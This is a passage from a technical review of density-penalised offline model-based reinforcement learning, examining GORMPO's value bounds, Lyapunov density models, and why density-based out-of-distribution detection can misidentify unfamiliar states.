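U(π) now adds up the density penalty u. The inequality compares π̂ with the best policy that mostly stays in dense regions, and δ sets how far that policy may stray from them.

Better density estimation lowers ε_density, which reduces the extra allowance, ε_density/(1 − γ), and so shrinks the set of policies available for comparison. Tumay and colleagues say the opposite, that better estimation permits comparison with a less conservative set. The allowance matters little, because their proof contains a simpler inequality without δ. That inequality subtracts 2λU(π) and has 2λ·ε_density in place of 4λ·ε_density.

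### How the proof works

The first step extends the switching argument to a learned reward. MOPO's theorem assumed that the model and reality share a reward function, though the algorithm predicted rewards. With a learned reward, each substitution also changes one reward by at most ε_reward. The discount weights 1 + γ + γ² + … add up to 1/(1 − γ), so the discounted reward changes total at most ε_reward/(1 − γ).

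Next, the model-error assumption bounds the effect of each wrong transition:

γ|G(s, a)| ≤ γcC·E[u(s′, a)] + γc·ε_approx

The coefficient γcC equals λ, so a penalty of λu would cancel the first term exactly. But the algorithm can only subtract λû, because it has only the fitted density, not the true one.

Both tanh and max(·, 0) are 1-Lipschitz, meaning that neither moves two inputs further apart. The shortfalls τ − log p and τ − log p_θ differ by at most ε_density, so the penalties u and û do too. For instance, shortfalls of 1.0 and 1.1 give penalties of 0.762 and 0.800. Replacing u with û therefore changes the reward by at most λ·ε_density per step and the discounted total by at most λ·ε_density/(1 − γ), which completes the value bound.

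This step would also work without tanh, since max(·, 0) is already 1-Lipschitz. The penalty would then be linear above zero and never smaller than the tanh penalty, so it would satisfy the model-error assumption with the same C. The theorem therefore gives no reason to prefer tanh, and the argument for using it is that it keeps the penalty's scale manageable.

Among density errors, only overestimates can break the value bound. If the flow overestimates the density of an unfamiliar point, û is too small and the simulator is too optimistic. If it underestimates the density of an ordinary point, the bound still holds, but the agent may avoid good behaviour, and the optimality gap includes this loss.

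The theorem for CORMPO, the earlier algorithm, has no density-error term because Tumay and colleagues tied model error directly to the fitted density there. However, its optimality gap includes a term for CORMPO's bonus, λ/(1 − γ) times the largest bonus, which GORMPO's gap does not have. Using û instead of u in GORMPO's model-error assumption could remove its density-error term too, and would make the assumption easier to examine, since û is known at every point.

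### Does low density bound model error?

One can always satisfy the model-error assumption for some C by setting ε_approx = 2, because d never exceeds 2. But with r_max = 1 and γ = 0.99, the value bound then subtracts 19,800 from a return that can't exceed 100. The assumption is useful only if ε_approx is tiny at every state and action.

The hopper that falsely snaps upright violates this condition, because u is close to 0 there while d is close to 2. One such state-action pair raises ε_approx to nearly 2 for the whole bound. CORMPO's version is less vulnerable to this problem because it uses the density of (s, a).

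Deterministic environments, such as the standard simulated robots, pose a more basic problem. The real next state is a single point, but the learned model predicts a Gaussian, which gives any single point zero probability, so d is 2 everywhere, however narrow and well centred the Gaussian is. MOPO's bound has the same weakness.

Yu and colleagues describe replacing d with the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other, so distributions can count as close even if they don't overlap. This requires a limit on how sharply the value V changes between nearby states, and they say such a limit is generally impossible to verify in their setting. For example, V may change very sharply when a hopper is about to tip over.

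Tumay and colleagues support the model-error assumption with an error bound for transformers, arguing that higher density means more nearby samples and therefore smaller errors. The bound assumes that the real dynamics change smoothly, and it does not show that the tanh of a log-density shortfall is the right measure of error. Their robot experiments also take their settings from MOPO, whose dynamics models are ordinary feedforward networks rather than transformers. It is safer to call the density a "coverage proxy", as they do elsewhere.

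### An error that nobody can measure

The density-error assumption fails wherever the data density p is zero. In those regions log p is minus infinity but the flow's log-likelihood is finite, so no finite ε_density can bound the difference.

This failure is partly repairable, because the proof only requires u and û to be close. If the flow's log-likelihood in the gap is 10 below the threshold, both penalties are almost exactly 1 and the infinite error does no harm. The error does harm when the flow's log-likelihood in the gap is above the threshold, so that û is 0 where u is 1. A bound on |û − u| would be a more sensible assumption, but checking it still requires the true density.

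Tumay and colleagues acknowledge that they can't measure ε_density or verify the assumption theoretically. They offer the average log-likelihood of test data as indirect evidence, but this average doesn't measure errors at points the recorded data don't cover. Even on recorded data, it doesn't show how close the flow is to the true density, because the best achievable average is unknown.

Comparing two flows can show that at least one of them is wrong. On the sparse hopper test data, the average log-likelihood was about −258 for RealNVP and +8 for the neural ODE. If both scores are in the same units, the flows differ by 266 on average, so at least one is off by 133 or more, but Tumay and colleagues caution that the scores of different density models are not on a common scale.

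### How loose the bound is

If r_max = 1, γ = 0.99 and C = 1, then c = 100, λ = 99, and returns lie between −100 and 100. The table shows how much an error of 0.01 in each quantity reduces the two guarantees.

| Source of error | Value bound | Optimality gap |
|---|---|---|
| Density (ε_density) | 99 | 396 |
| Model, where density is high (ε_approx) | 99 | 198 |
| Reward (ε_reward) | 1 | 2 |

If the fitted density is off by about 1%, an error of 0.01 nats (units of natural logarithm), a policy with a perfect penalised return of 100 would have a guaranteed real return of only 1. The bound on the optimality gap is wider than the whole range of possible returns, so it guarantees nothing. To reduce the loss in the value bound to 1, the flow would have to match the true density to about one part in 10,000 at every point.

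The bound is so loose because the horizon enters it twice. An error can occur at each of roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps, and each error could forfeit the entire remaining return, up to r_max/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.9, the same density error would reduce the return by only 9% of its maximum. A recent bound by Ni and colleagues, for a method without a penalty, also multiplies model error by r_max/(1 − γ)². But it averages the error over the states a policy visits, which is less demanding than a limit that must hold everywhere.

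The bound is therefore far too loose to certify that a policy is safe. It does explain the direction of several effects, such as why overestimating density is dangerous and why λ should rise when the model gets worse quickly outside the data. It also suggests that density errors matter more over long horizons.

### The theoretical weight and the tuned one

GORMPO's tuned values of λ range from 0.05 to 0.8, so the theoretical value of 99 is about 120 to 2,000 times larger. These numbers are not directly comparable, because λ scales with the reward and C is unknown. For the hopper, though, adjusting for reward makes the difference larger. A good policy earns about 3.6 per step, so r_max is at least about 3.6 and the theoretical λ is at least about 356 for C = 1.

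On the hospital task, rewards lie between −2 and 2, and the formula gives a λ of 198. Episodes last only six steps, which limits the value at stake, and therefore the theoretical λ, to about 12. This is still about 60 times the tuned value of 0.2 for RealNVP.

On the hopper, λ = 0.8 satisfies the formula only if C is about 0.002 or less. Leaving the data entirely would then add at most 0.002 to a model error that can be as large as 2, and a model that reliable outside its data would hardly need a penalty.

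The proof also shows that when λ is too small, the value bound falls by a further (γcC − λ)·Û(π), where Û(π) is the discounted sum of the fitted penalty û. This term is zero for a policy that is never penalised. With γcC = 99 and λ = 0.8, the bound falls by about 98 for a policy that incurs the full penalty on 1% of its steps. In practice, a tuned λ lets the agent accept some unfamiliarity in exchange for reward, while the theoretical λ would almost forbid it.

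### Full rollouts in theory, short ones in practice

Both optimality theorems assume that training finds the best policy over full-length rollouts in the penalised model. Real algorithms use rollouts of a few steps and rely on a critic to estimate the remaining return. In *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024) tested how much this matters by replacing the learned dynamics model with the real simulator and changing nothing else. This reduced both the model error and the penalties in MOPO-style methods to zero. According to MOPO's theorem, the resulting policy should have been optimal.

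The score on one hopper dataset fell from 112.6 to 6.1, and on the matching walker2d dataset from 115.2 to 7.7. The halfcheetah score fell much less, from 74.6 to 72.2 on one dataset. Sims and colleagues trace the failures to states that a rollout can reach only at its last step. The critic's value for such a state is used in the training targets of earlier states, but no imagined transition starts there, so nothing corrects that value if it is too high. The policy then learns to reach these states. In a simple two-dimensional environment, supplying the correct values for these states, 0.4% of those in training, restored learning.

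GORMPO's density penalty depends on the records, not on the model's error, so it would remain even with a perfect model. It might therefore discourage some of these last-step states, though Sims and colleagues did not test density penalties. But the penalty subtracts at most λ from the reward for reaching such a state, while the critic's uncorrected value there can keep growing. So with rollouts of three to five steps, GORMPO could satisfy all four assumptions and still train a policy far from the π̂ in its theorem.

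## Staying near the data over a whole trajectory

A state can be common in the training data and still lead only to unfamiliar ones. Kang, Gradu and colleagues (2022), in *Lyapunov Density Models*, argue that a density limit applied one step at a time doesn't account for this, and they propose a modified density that takes later steps into account. Their method is a constraint that forbids some actions, whereas GORMPO's penalty only lowers the reward, so the criticism applies to it differently.

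### Familiar steps into a dead end

*Keeping learning-based control safe by regulating distributional shift* (Kang, 2022) gives the example of a drone flying straight towards a tree. If the drone only avoids actions that would cause a crash at the next step, it can keep flying straight until it is too close to turn. Kang calls such a position irrecoverable, meaning that the drone has not crashed yet but can no longer avoid crashing.

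A limit on the current density alone can allow an action that makes a later drop below the limit unavoidable. Kang and colleagues illustrate this with a small graph in which an agent has two available actions, both above the required density. Action 1 leads to states from which every path falls below the requirement, while action 2 leads to a path that stays above it.

Planning several steps ahead helps only if the plan is long enough. For every planning horizon H, Kang and colleagues construct a dataset on which an H-step density limit fails, even if the planner has the exact dynamics and the exact density. The agent moves along the whole numbers, starting at 0. Its action is the number it adds to its position, and the reward equals the action, so moving right pays. For H = 3, the records cover eight cases with probability 1/8 each:

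- moving left by one from 0, −1 or −2;
- staying put at −3;
- moving right by one from 0, 1 or 2;
- taking a random action at 3.

Suppose the random action at 3 is one of 100 possibilities, so each has a probability of 1/800. A planner that requires a density of at least 1/8 over three steps accepts three moves to the right, because they end at 3 before the agent has to act there. These moves earn 3, while three moves to the left earn −3. After the first move, the planner replans from 1, where no three-step plan meets the limit. The only recorded action there is another move right, which takes the agent closer to 3.

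Position 3 appears in the records as often as position 1 or 2, but the actions taken there are so scattered that none is common. A limit on state density alone would therefore not detect the problem.

A four-step planner would avoid this trap, but a longer corridor would catch it. The example shows that no single horizon works for every dataset, though a long enough horizon may work for a particular one. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) relies on this for physical safety. It assumes that a violation always follows within H* steps of the agent entering an irrecoverable state, so a planner that looks far enough ahead can avoid such states. A designer working with density rarely knows H*. Kang and colleagues add that long plans take a lot of computation and accumulate model error, and that planners of this kind often look only 10 or 20 steps ahead.

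### Adding the future to the density

Let E(s, a) = −log p(s, a), which a flow can compute. E is high where the data are sparse. A Lyapunov density model (LDM) is a continuous function G(s, a) with two properties:

- Density: G(s, a) ≥ E(s, a) for every state and action.
- Continuation: if action a leads from s to s′, some action a′ satisfies G(s′, a′) ≤ G(s, a).

An ordinary density limit with threshold τ requires log p(s, a) ≥ τ, while the LDM limit requires G(s, a) ≤ −τ. If an action meets the LDM limit, the density property ensures that log p(s, a) is at least τ, and the continuation property ensures that at least one action at the next state also meets the limit. An agent that starts with such an action can therefore stay at or above the threshold forever. Control theorists call a set of states and actions with this property control-invariant. The model is named after Lyapunov functions,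 which control theorists use to show that a system can remain near a resting point.

The guarantee assumes deterministic dynamics, and it does not help an agent that starts in a dead end, however dense the data are there.

Many functions satisfy the two properties. The least restrictive is

G(s₀, a₀) = min over later actions of [ max over t ≥ 0 of E(s_t, a_t) ]

This takes the best available continuation and returns E at its least familiar step. To compute it, Kang and colleagues start with G = E and repeat the update

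G(s, a) ← max{ E(s, a), min over a′ of γG(s′, a′) }

With γ = 1, each update extends the calculation one step further into the future. The update resembles a critic's training target, but it takes a maximum instead of adding up rewards.

In the three-step corridor, the updates change only the moves to the right:

| Position and action | Density | E | Final G |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, −1 or −2, move left | 1/8 | 2.08 | 2.08 |
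| −3, stay | 1/8 | 2.08 | 2.08 |
| 0, 1 or 2, move right | 1/8 | 2.08 | 6.68 |
| 3, stay | 1/800 | 6.68 | 6.68 |

The first update raises G for moving right from 2, the second for moving right from 1, and the third for moving right from 0. A limit of 2.08 then rules out a first move to the right, so the agent goes left and can stay at −3 forever.

How much G differs from E depends on how the data were collected. Kang and colleagues show this with a two-dimensional system that spirals outwards when left alone. If the data come from random actions centred on zero, the densest region contains mostly actions too weak to hold the system in place, so the agent can remain in only a very small part of that region. With data from a stabilising controller, the agent can remain in most of the dense region. An ordinary density limit is less misleading when the recorded operator was already stabilising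 the system.

A discount factor below 1 makes the LDM less sensitive to distant states. In a 12-step version of the corridor, E is 3.26 for ordinary moves and 7.86 at the bad end. With γ = 0.9, the bad end contributes only 0.9¹² × 7.86 = 2.22 at the start, so G stays at 3.26 and the limit no longer distinguishes right from left. Kang and colleagues say that discounting makes distant densities count as lower than they are, but when densities are below 1, as here, it makes them count as higher.

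### Learning the function from records

Kang and colleagues train a network for G. They also train a policy to pick the action with the lowest G, since an exact minimum over continuous actions is hard to compute. Training uses recorded transitions and needs no dynamics model, but it does require values of G for actions that are not in the records. If those values are too low, unfamiliar actions look safe, so they add a term that pushes G up for such actions.

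Their error analysis uses a quantity R, the largest factor by which an agent can increase the density by acting well from any recorded starting point. Let ε_fit be the average error of each fitting step, and let ε_density bound the error of the flow's log-likelihood, as in GORMPO's theory. After many updates, if the agent's first action meets the LDM limit, then for any later step t there is a sequence of actions with

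log p(s_t, a_t) ≥ γ^(−t) · [ τ − R·ε_fit·e^(ε_density) / (e^τ(1 − γ)) ] − ε_density

This version applies to discrete probabilities. For continuous densities, Kang and colleagues can only bound the size of the region where it may fail.

The factor γ^(−t) weakens the guarantee quickly. With τ = −2, γ = 0.9 and no errors, the guaranteed log-density after 20 steps is only −16.4. A low τ also magnifies fitting errors, because they are divided by e^τ.

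Setting γ = 1 avoids the exponential loss when the difference between G and E becomes negligible after a limited number of steps, as in the corridor. For the three-step version, R is 100, because an agent at position 3 can return to a part of the corridor where the density is 100 times higher. Even with a perfect flow, the learned LDM is then certain to avoid the trap only if ε_fit is below about 0.00025. The LDM still has a theoretical advantage over an ordinary density limit, which has no guarantee beyond its planning horizon and needs extra smoothness assumptions within it, but a network would have to fit G very accurately to benefit from that advantage.

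The bound on ε_density is also as doubtful here as it was for GORMPO.

### Tests on a hopper, a lander and a simulated patient

Kang and colleagues tested the LDM on three simulated tasks. A hopper had to reach a chosen position, a lunar lander had to touch down on a pad, and an insulin controller had to keep a patient's blood glucose near 140. The datasets contained about 8.5 million, 1.65 million and 1 million transitions, respectively. The hopper and lander data came from noisy expert policies, and the glucose data came from a conventional feedback controller. E came from a neural spline flow, which transforms each coordinate with a flexible curve, whereas RealNVP only rescales and shifts it.

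At each step, the controller sampled 1,024 random actions, or 8,000 for the lander, and discarded those that broke the limit. It chose the remaining action with the best reward predicted by a learned dynamics model. If no action passed, a backup policy trained to satisfy the limit took over. Kang and colleagues compared limits on the LDM, on the flow's density and on the disagreement among five dynamics models, and also tested a controller with no limit. They used five random seeds and compared median rewards.

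The controller without a limit rarely succeeded. The density and ensemble limits improved on it, and the LDM limit did best in all three tasks.

The results depended heavily on the threshold, which Kang and colleagues expressed as a percentile of the limiting function's values on the dataset, from 0 (loosest) to 100 (strictest). In their example runs with the LDM, the hopper fell over at 0, reached its target at 50 and stood still at 100, which kept it close to the data but did not complete the task. They compared the methods at each one's best threshold and by total reward over a range of thresholds. The total gives less credit to a method that works only at one setting.

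These results support the LDM over a one-step density limit, but not over a longer one. The controller planned only one step ahead in all three tasks, so the ordinary density limit did not account for later states. A density limit over 10 steps would have been a stronger baseline.

The LDM may also have had extra information. For the hopper and the lander, Kang and colleagues manually assigned very low densities to the points where episodes ended early, such as falls, before training the LDM. The competing density limit used the flow's own output, so it apparently did not benefit from these labels. Information about failures was especially valuable because Kang and colleagues used the failure rate as a proxy for leaving the data. The labels can't explain the glucose result, because that task had none.

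Later work developed related filters that can be added to an existing policy. *In-Distribution Barrier Functions* describes one that wraps any reference policy and encourages the system to stay close to recorded safe demonstrations. *Learning Conservative Neural Control Barrier Functions from Offline Data* (2025) cites that work and LDMs, and also learns its filter from a fixed dataset. *V-OCBF* (2025) learns a safety function offline and combines it with a learned dynamics model to correct a reference action at run time. According to the paper, approximation, limited data and model error can break the guarantee in practice, so the problem that Kang and colleagues analysed remains.

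### Can a penalised agent look ahead?

A reward penalty is less short-sighted than a one-step limit because the critic's value estimates include later penalties. In the three-step corridor, suppose that an agent at position 3 can only stay there, with no reward and a penalty of λ per step. With γ = 0.99, going right is worth about 2.97 − 97λ and going left about −2.97, so going left is better if λ is above about 0.06. With such a λ and an accurate critic, the agent avoids the trap without an LDM.

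Short rollouts limit this foresight, though not always. Positions 1 and 2 are in the records, so rollouts that start there soon reach the end of the corridor, and updates to the critic can carry the penalty back to position 0. A dead end outside the records is harder to learn about, because a five-step rollout may enter it and stop before most of the penalties occur. The remaining penalties are then counted only through the critic's estimate for the last state.

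That estimate can be badly wrong, as Sims and colleagues found on walker2d. Without a penalty, the critic's values grew large enough to imply rewards of around 10⁸ per step, while the rewards in the rollouts stayed below 10. To correct this, they trained several critics and used the lowest estimate. With the real simulator as the dynamics model, this method scored 107.2 on the hopper dataset where the uncertainty-penalised method had collapsed to 6.1. They also found that the usual uncertainty penalties tend to be high where the critics disagree, so those penalties may help partly by keeping the agent away from states with unreliable values.

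### A penalty is a price

Even with a perfect critic, a small penalty doesn't guarantee that the agent stays near the data. GORMPO's penalty for k steps below the threshold totals at most kλ before discounting, so a large enough predicted reward can outweigh it.

The weights Tumay and colleagues chose by tuning are low enough for this to matter. On the hospital task, with RealNVP's λ of 0.2, an agent that spent all six steps of an episode outside the data would receive a total penalty of at most 1.2, while the rewards for a single step can differ by 4. On the hopper, where λ was 0.8, rewards in the region they thinned out ranged from about 0.55 to 3.89, so the difference between a poor step and a good one there could outweigh four steps of the full penalty.

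Adding up penalties also ranks trajectories differently from an LDM, which uses only the least familiar step. Suppose one trajectory spends 100 steps just below the threshold, with a shortfall of 0.1 each time, and another makes a single jump far outside the data. Before discounting, GORMPO's penalty is about 10λ for the first trajectory and λ for the second, but the LDM ranks the second as worse. The LDM's ranking is safer if the dynamics model is still accurate just below the threshold but fails far from the data.

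In GORMPO's optimality theorem, the limit on the comparison policies also applies to the discounted total. For γ = 0.99, a limit of 0.5 allows one completely unfamiliar step at step 69 or later, whereas a per-step limit would never allow one.

However, a large enough penalty can act as a constraint. In *Safe Value Functions*, Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) studied deterministic systems in which an agent must never enter a set of failure states, and reaching one ends the task. If failure always happens within T steps of becoming unavoidable, there is a finite penalty above which every optimal policy avoids failure whenever it can and is also optimal for the constrained problem. Raising the penalty further does no harm in theory, but it can make learning harder in practice.

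The required penalty grows with T because discounting makes a later failure count for less. For rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the formula from Massiani and colleagues gives a sufficient worst-case penalty of about 68 when T is 50 and about 655 when T is 200. These are one-time penalties for a failure that ends the task, so they aren't directly comparable with GORMPO's λ, which applies at every step outside the data. Massiani and colleagues note that the required penalty is higher still if the agent can return and keep earning reward, as it can under GORMPO.

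Their result also applies only when the designer wants no failures. That may be too strict for density, because GORMPO's threshold classifies 1% of ordinary records as low-density. A designer might prefer to allow occasional low-density steps, but Massiani and colleagues show that a penalty alone cannot reliably keep failures within a chosen nonzero limit. In their example, an agent can either stay safe for no reward or take a reward of 1 and then fail, and it is allowed to fail up to 10% of the time. The best policy always fails if the penalty is below 10 and never fails if it is above 10. At exactly 10, every mixture of the two choices is equally good, so the agent has no incentive to keep its failure rate to 10%. To hold an agent to a chosen rate of low-density steps, the designer would have to constrain the rate itself.

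## Why low density and unfamiliarity are different things

A density penalty treats a low log p(x) as a sign that the agent has left its training data. Errors in the fitted flow can make this sign unreliable, but even an exact density can mislead, because it changes with the coordinates used to describe a state and can be highest at a point that never occurs. Flows also have a problem when the data form separate clusters.

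### Density depends on the coordinates

Stretching a region lowers the density there. If y = f(x) is an invertible change of coordinates, the change-of-variables formula gives the new log-likelihood as log p(x) − log |det ∂f/∂x|. Le Lan and Dinh (2021) use this formula in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* to show that a change of coordinates can change how points rank by density, even when the true distribution is known.

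Their simplest case uses the cumulative distribution function F(x), which is the probability of a value no larger than x. The slope of F at x is the density p(x), so if u = F(x), the density of u is p(x)/p(x) = 1 everywhere. If a robot's lean angle follows a normal distribution, for example, the average lean is about 90 times as dense as a lean three standard deviations away. Both leans have density 1 when described by u, although u still identifies the angle exactly. GORMPO's threshold would then be log 1 = 0, no point would fall below it, and the penalty would vanish. The same construction works in many dimensions if each coordinate is transformed by its cumulative distribution function conditional on the earlier coordinates.

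Other maps can produce almost any ranking of points by density. For any continuous function s(x) that stays above some positive number, replacing the last coordinate with the integral of p/s along it stretches space by p(x)/s(x) at each point, so the density at x's new position is exactly s(x). Le Lan and Dinh also show that, in two or more dimensions, a map can leave a Gaussian distribution unchanged while swapping a point near the centre with one in the tail. Even if a flow's output looks Gaussian, that does not determine which records should land near the centre.

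Standardising the data or rotating the axes does not change the penalty, provided the flow fits equally well. Like a change of units, any map y = Ax + b shifts τ and every log-likelihood by the same amount.

Nonlinear changes do matter, including quite ordinary ones. Take a laboratory value x whose natural logarithm is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A designer could reasonably give the density model either x or log x. With a perfect density and a 1st-percentile threshold, the two choices penalise different patients:

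| Input to the density model | Penalty below x = | Penalty above x = |
|---|---|---|
| x | 0.013 | 10.2 |
| log x | 0.076 | 13.1 |

A patient with x = 0.05 receives no penalty under the first choice and 82% of the maximum under the second. A patient with x = 12 receives 49% of the maximum under the first choice and no penalty under the second.

Something rare can also have high density if it always looks the same. Le Lan and Dinh construct an image in which nearly all pixels are shades of black, spread over a cube of colour values 10 units wide. About one pixel in a thousand is white, but the white pixels fill a cube only 1 unit wide, so the two groups have the same density. The only pixels with low density are a dark grey that is hard to tell from the black. Similarly, a disconnected hospital sensor that always returns the same reading might appear in only 0.1% of patient records, yet that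 reading could still have a very high density. An agent could then steer imagined patients towards it without penalty.

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, point out that a density of zero stays zero under any invertible map, so no change of coordinates can give a point outside the support a higher density than one inside it. Le Lan and Dinh reply that deep density models spread probability over the whole space, and that any Gaussian noise in the data makes the true density positive everywhere too. A flow with a Gaussian base never gives a density of zero, so Zhang and colleagues' point doesn't apply to a penalty built on one.

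A more practical defence is that a designer can choose suitable coordinates. A dynamics model interpolates between records, so its error depends on how close the nearest records are and how quickly the dynamics change between them. If equal distances in the chosen coordinates correspond to roughly equal changes in behaviour, density is a reasonable measure of how much relevant data the model had. For a robot, joint angles and velocities probably come close to meeting this condition, except near contact with the ground. The cumulative-distribution coordinates don't meet it, because they compress the tails so much that a tiny change in u can correspond to a large change in lean.

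Le Lan and Dinh accept that a particular choice of coordinates can work if the designer justifies it from knowledge of the task. They also recommend density ratios, p(x)/b(x), where b is a background distribution that describes what anomalies might look like. A change of coordinates multiplies both densities by the same factor, so the ratio stays the same. An ordinary density threshold is the special case in which b is uniform, and the choice of coordinates determines which distribution counts as uniform.

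### The densest point may never occur

For a standard normal distribution in d dimensions,

log p(z) = −(d/2) log 2π − ‖z‖²/2

At the centre ‖z‖² is 0, while for random samples it averages d, so the log-density at the centre is about d/2 nats higher than at a typical sample. The difference is 7 nats for the hopper flow, which has 14 input dimensions, and 36.5 nats for the hospital flow, which has 73. Yet samples almost never land near the centre, because so little of the volume is there. In 14 dimensions, about one sample in a million falls within a distance of 1, and most lie at a distance of around √14 ≈ 3.7. The region where nearly all samples fall is called the typical set.

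A penalty on low density alone never applies at the centre. For a 14-dimensional standard normal, GORMPO's threshold lies 5.4 from the centre, and the log-likelihood at the centre is 14.6 nats above the threshold. CORMPO's linear formula is worse here because it also rewards high density. In 73 dimensions, an agent at the centre would receive 36.5λ more per step than at a typical record.

How much harm this does depends on the task. If the data really are Gaussian, the centre is √d from a typical record, which is closer than two typical records are to each other, at √(2d). The dynamics model then interpolates among records that surround the centre, which should be relatively easy. The hospital task is more concerning. Real patients' readings fluctuate, but a model trained to predict averages can produce traces that are too smooth. An imagined patient whose readings all stay at their average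 would look unlike any real patient and still get one of the highest possible densities.

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, proposed a two-sided test that rejects log-likelihoods that are too high as well as too low. It accepts a batch of M points if

| −(1/M) Σ log p(x_m) − H | ≤ ε

Here H is the entropy, the average of −log p over the distribution, estimated from the training data. The threshold ε is a high percentile, such as the 99th, of the left-hand side computed on many random batches of held-back validation data. For a single point z and a d-dimensional standard normal, the condition becomes ½|d − ‖z‖²| ≤ ε, which describes a shell around the origin with radius near √d.

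To turn this into a penalty, a designer could replace the shortfall with max(|log p(x) + H| − ε, 0). But a reward penalty is computed for one imagined state at a time (M = 1), which makes the test weak when there are few dimensions. For a 14-dimensional normal, ε must be about 7.6 to keep false alarms at 1%, but the centre deviates by only 7, so it passes. In 73 dimensions ε is about 16, and the centre fails clearly. Using a separate percentile cutoff for each side helps. In 14 dimensions, cutting off 0.5% at each end excludes everything within a distance of 2.0 from the centre.

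The test also discards most of the information in z by reducing it to a length. Osada, Takahashi and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Reconstruction Error and Typicality-based Penalty*, give the example of the vector (√5, 0, 0, 0, 0). Its length is exactly typical for five dimensions, although its first entry is unusual. In 73 dimensions, the corresponding vector has one coordinate 8.5 standard deviations from its mean and all the others at their means. GORMPO's one-sided penalty has the same weakness. Its threshold in 73 dimensions is a length of about 10.2, so one coordinate could be 10 standard deviations from its mean without penalty if the others stayed at theirs.

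Unfamiliar data can also have the same log-likelihoods as the training data by coincidence. Nalisnick and colleagues found that a flow trained on celebrity faces gave photographs of animals and vehicles nearly the same spread of log-likelihoods as the faces. The test can wrongly reject familiar data too. *Intriguing Properties of Modern GANs* (2024) applied it to several generative adversarial networks and found that sets of their own training images fell outside the models' typical sets. A penalty with this fault would punish the agent for staying within its training data.

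Zhang and colleagues doubt that the typical set deserves special status. If a coin lands heads 75% of the time, the most likely single outcome of a long series of flips is all heads. The typical set contains only sequences with about 75% heads, so it excludes the all-heads sequence. But replacing one of its sequences with all-heads would produce a set of the same size with a slightly higher total probability. The typical set's high probability and small size therefore can't explain why all-heads should count as an anomaly.

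They also prove that no test based on a single number per input beats chance against every alternative distribution. For example, one can take samples from a two-dimensional standard normal and flip the sign of the second coordinate wherever the two signs differ. Every sample then lies in one of two opposite quadrants. The distribution has changed, but the log-likelihoods are distributed exactly as before, so neither a density test nor a typicality test can detect the change. This example matters less for a reward penalty, which only needs to identify states where the dynamics model is unreliable, not every change of distribution. The flipped points lie in regions the training data already cover, so the model should predict well there.

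### Why inputs that vary little score high

Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, explain high likelihoods for unfamiliar data through entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution is. Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, build on this account. Let P be the training distribution, Q an unfamiliar one and p_θ the fitted density. The average log-likelihood of data from Q is

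E_Q[log p_θ] = −KL(Q‖p_θ) − H(Q)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which flow training minimises for P. Unfamiliarity makes it large and pushes the score down. But low entropy pushes the score up, whether or not the data are familiar. Writing the same equation for P and subtracting gives

E_P[log p_θ] − E_Q[log p_θ] = KL(Q‖p_θ) − KL(P‖p_θ) + H(Q) − H(P)

A perfect model has KL(P‖p_θ) = 0. Even then, the unfamiliar data score higher on average whenever H(P) exceeds H(Q) by more than KL(Q‖p_θ).

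For example, let P be a standard normal in 14 dimensions, and let Q have the same centre but a standard deviation of 0.1 in every direction. The mismatch KL(Q‖P) is 25.3 nats, but Q's entropy is 32.2 nats lower than P's, so data from Q score 6.9 nats higher on average than data from P. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem also extend the comparison from averages to individual points with Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a random quantity falls far from its mean. In this example, their bound implies that a random point from Q scores higher than a random point from P at least 85% of the time.

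A policy can create a distribution like Q by keeping the state nearly constant. If a robot stands almost still in an average pose, or a simulated patient's readings barely change, the imagined states occupy a small region of high density. The penalty is then zero, even though no recorded episode was so static. The agent gains from this only if the learned reward is also high there, but that is when a penalty is supposed to help.

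A typicality test only partly solves the problem, as Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem point out, because it takes account of the entropy of the training data but not that of the incoming data. The score depends on the sum of KL and H(Q), and very different pairs can have the same sum. A likelihood ratio removes the entropy term. If R is the background distribution, with density r, then

E_Q[log p_θ − log r] = −KL(Q‖p_θ) + KL(Q‖R)

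so the ratio answers both the entropy problem and the coordinate problem. The difficulty is choosing R. One option that Le Lan and Dinh mention is the data distribution with noise added, which a designer could also use for robot states.

Kim and Yoon instead add random noise to each input before scoring it, with more noise for inputs that look less like the training data. The noise raises the entropy of unfamiliar inputs and so lowers their average likelihood. They measure similarity with a network already trained on a large image collection. Detection worked about as well when they scored the noise without the image, and the similarity measure alone did as well as either version or slightly better on nearly every pair of datasets. The network's features therefore accounted for most of the detection performance in these tests. A designer working with joint angles or blood pressures would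 need another measure of similarity, such as the distance to the nearest training record, and could then penalise that distance directly.

Zhang and colleagues argue that a perfect model would not fail on the image datasets behind this debate. They find it reasonable to assume that the datasets don't overlap, since nobody would expect to draw a house number from a distribution of animals and vehicles. For a perfect model, KL(Q‖p_θ) would then be infinite and the unfamiliar images would have zero density, so any high scores would have to come from estimation error. They concede that the non-overlap assumption is untestable. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020), however, argue in *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* that a failed likelihood test doesn't necessarily mean the model is badly calibrated.

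A very small estimation error can make unfamiliar inputs more likely than familiar ones under the model. Zhang and colleagues imagine a million equally likely familiar inputs and 10,000 unfamiliar ones that should have zero probability. If a model moves just 1% of its probability to the unfamiliar inputs, each becomes slightly more likely than any familiar one, yet the average log-likelihood of familiar data falls only from −13.8155 to −13.8255. With 100 unfamiliar inputs, the model needs to move only about 0.01%, and the average falls by 0.0001. Tumay and colleagues report test log-likelihoods as indirect evidence of a good fit, but these could look good despite an error of this kind.

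A better fit can make detection worse when the distributions overlap. Zhang and colleagues treated one trained flow as the true distribution and briefly trained a second flow on its samples. The second flow distinguished those samples from photographs of faces slightly better than the true density did.

A flow may assign high density to an unfamiliar state either because the true density there is high or because the flow has overestimated it. Robot data with noisy actions probably overlap with many unfamiliar states, so high densities there can be correct. Physical constraints rule out other unfamiliar states, so high densities there are errors. More training data or a better flow could reduce these errors, but would not lower a high density that is correct.

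### Bridges between clusters

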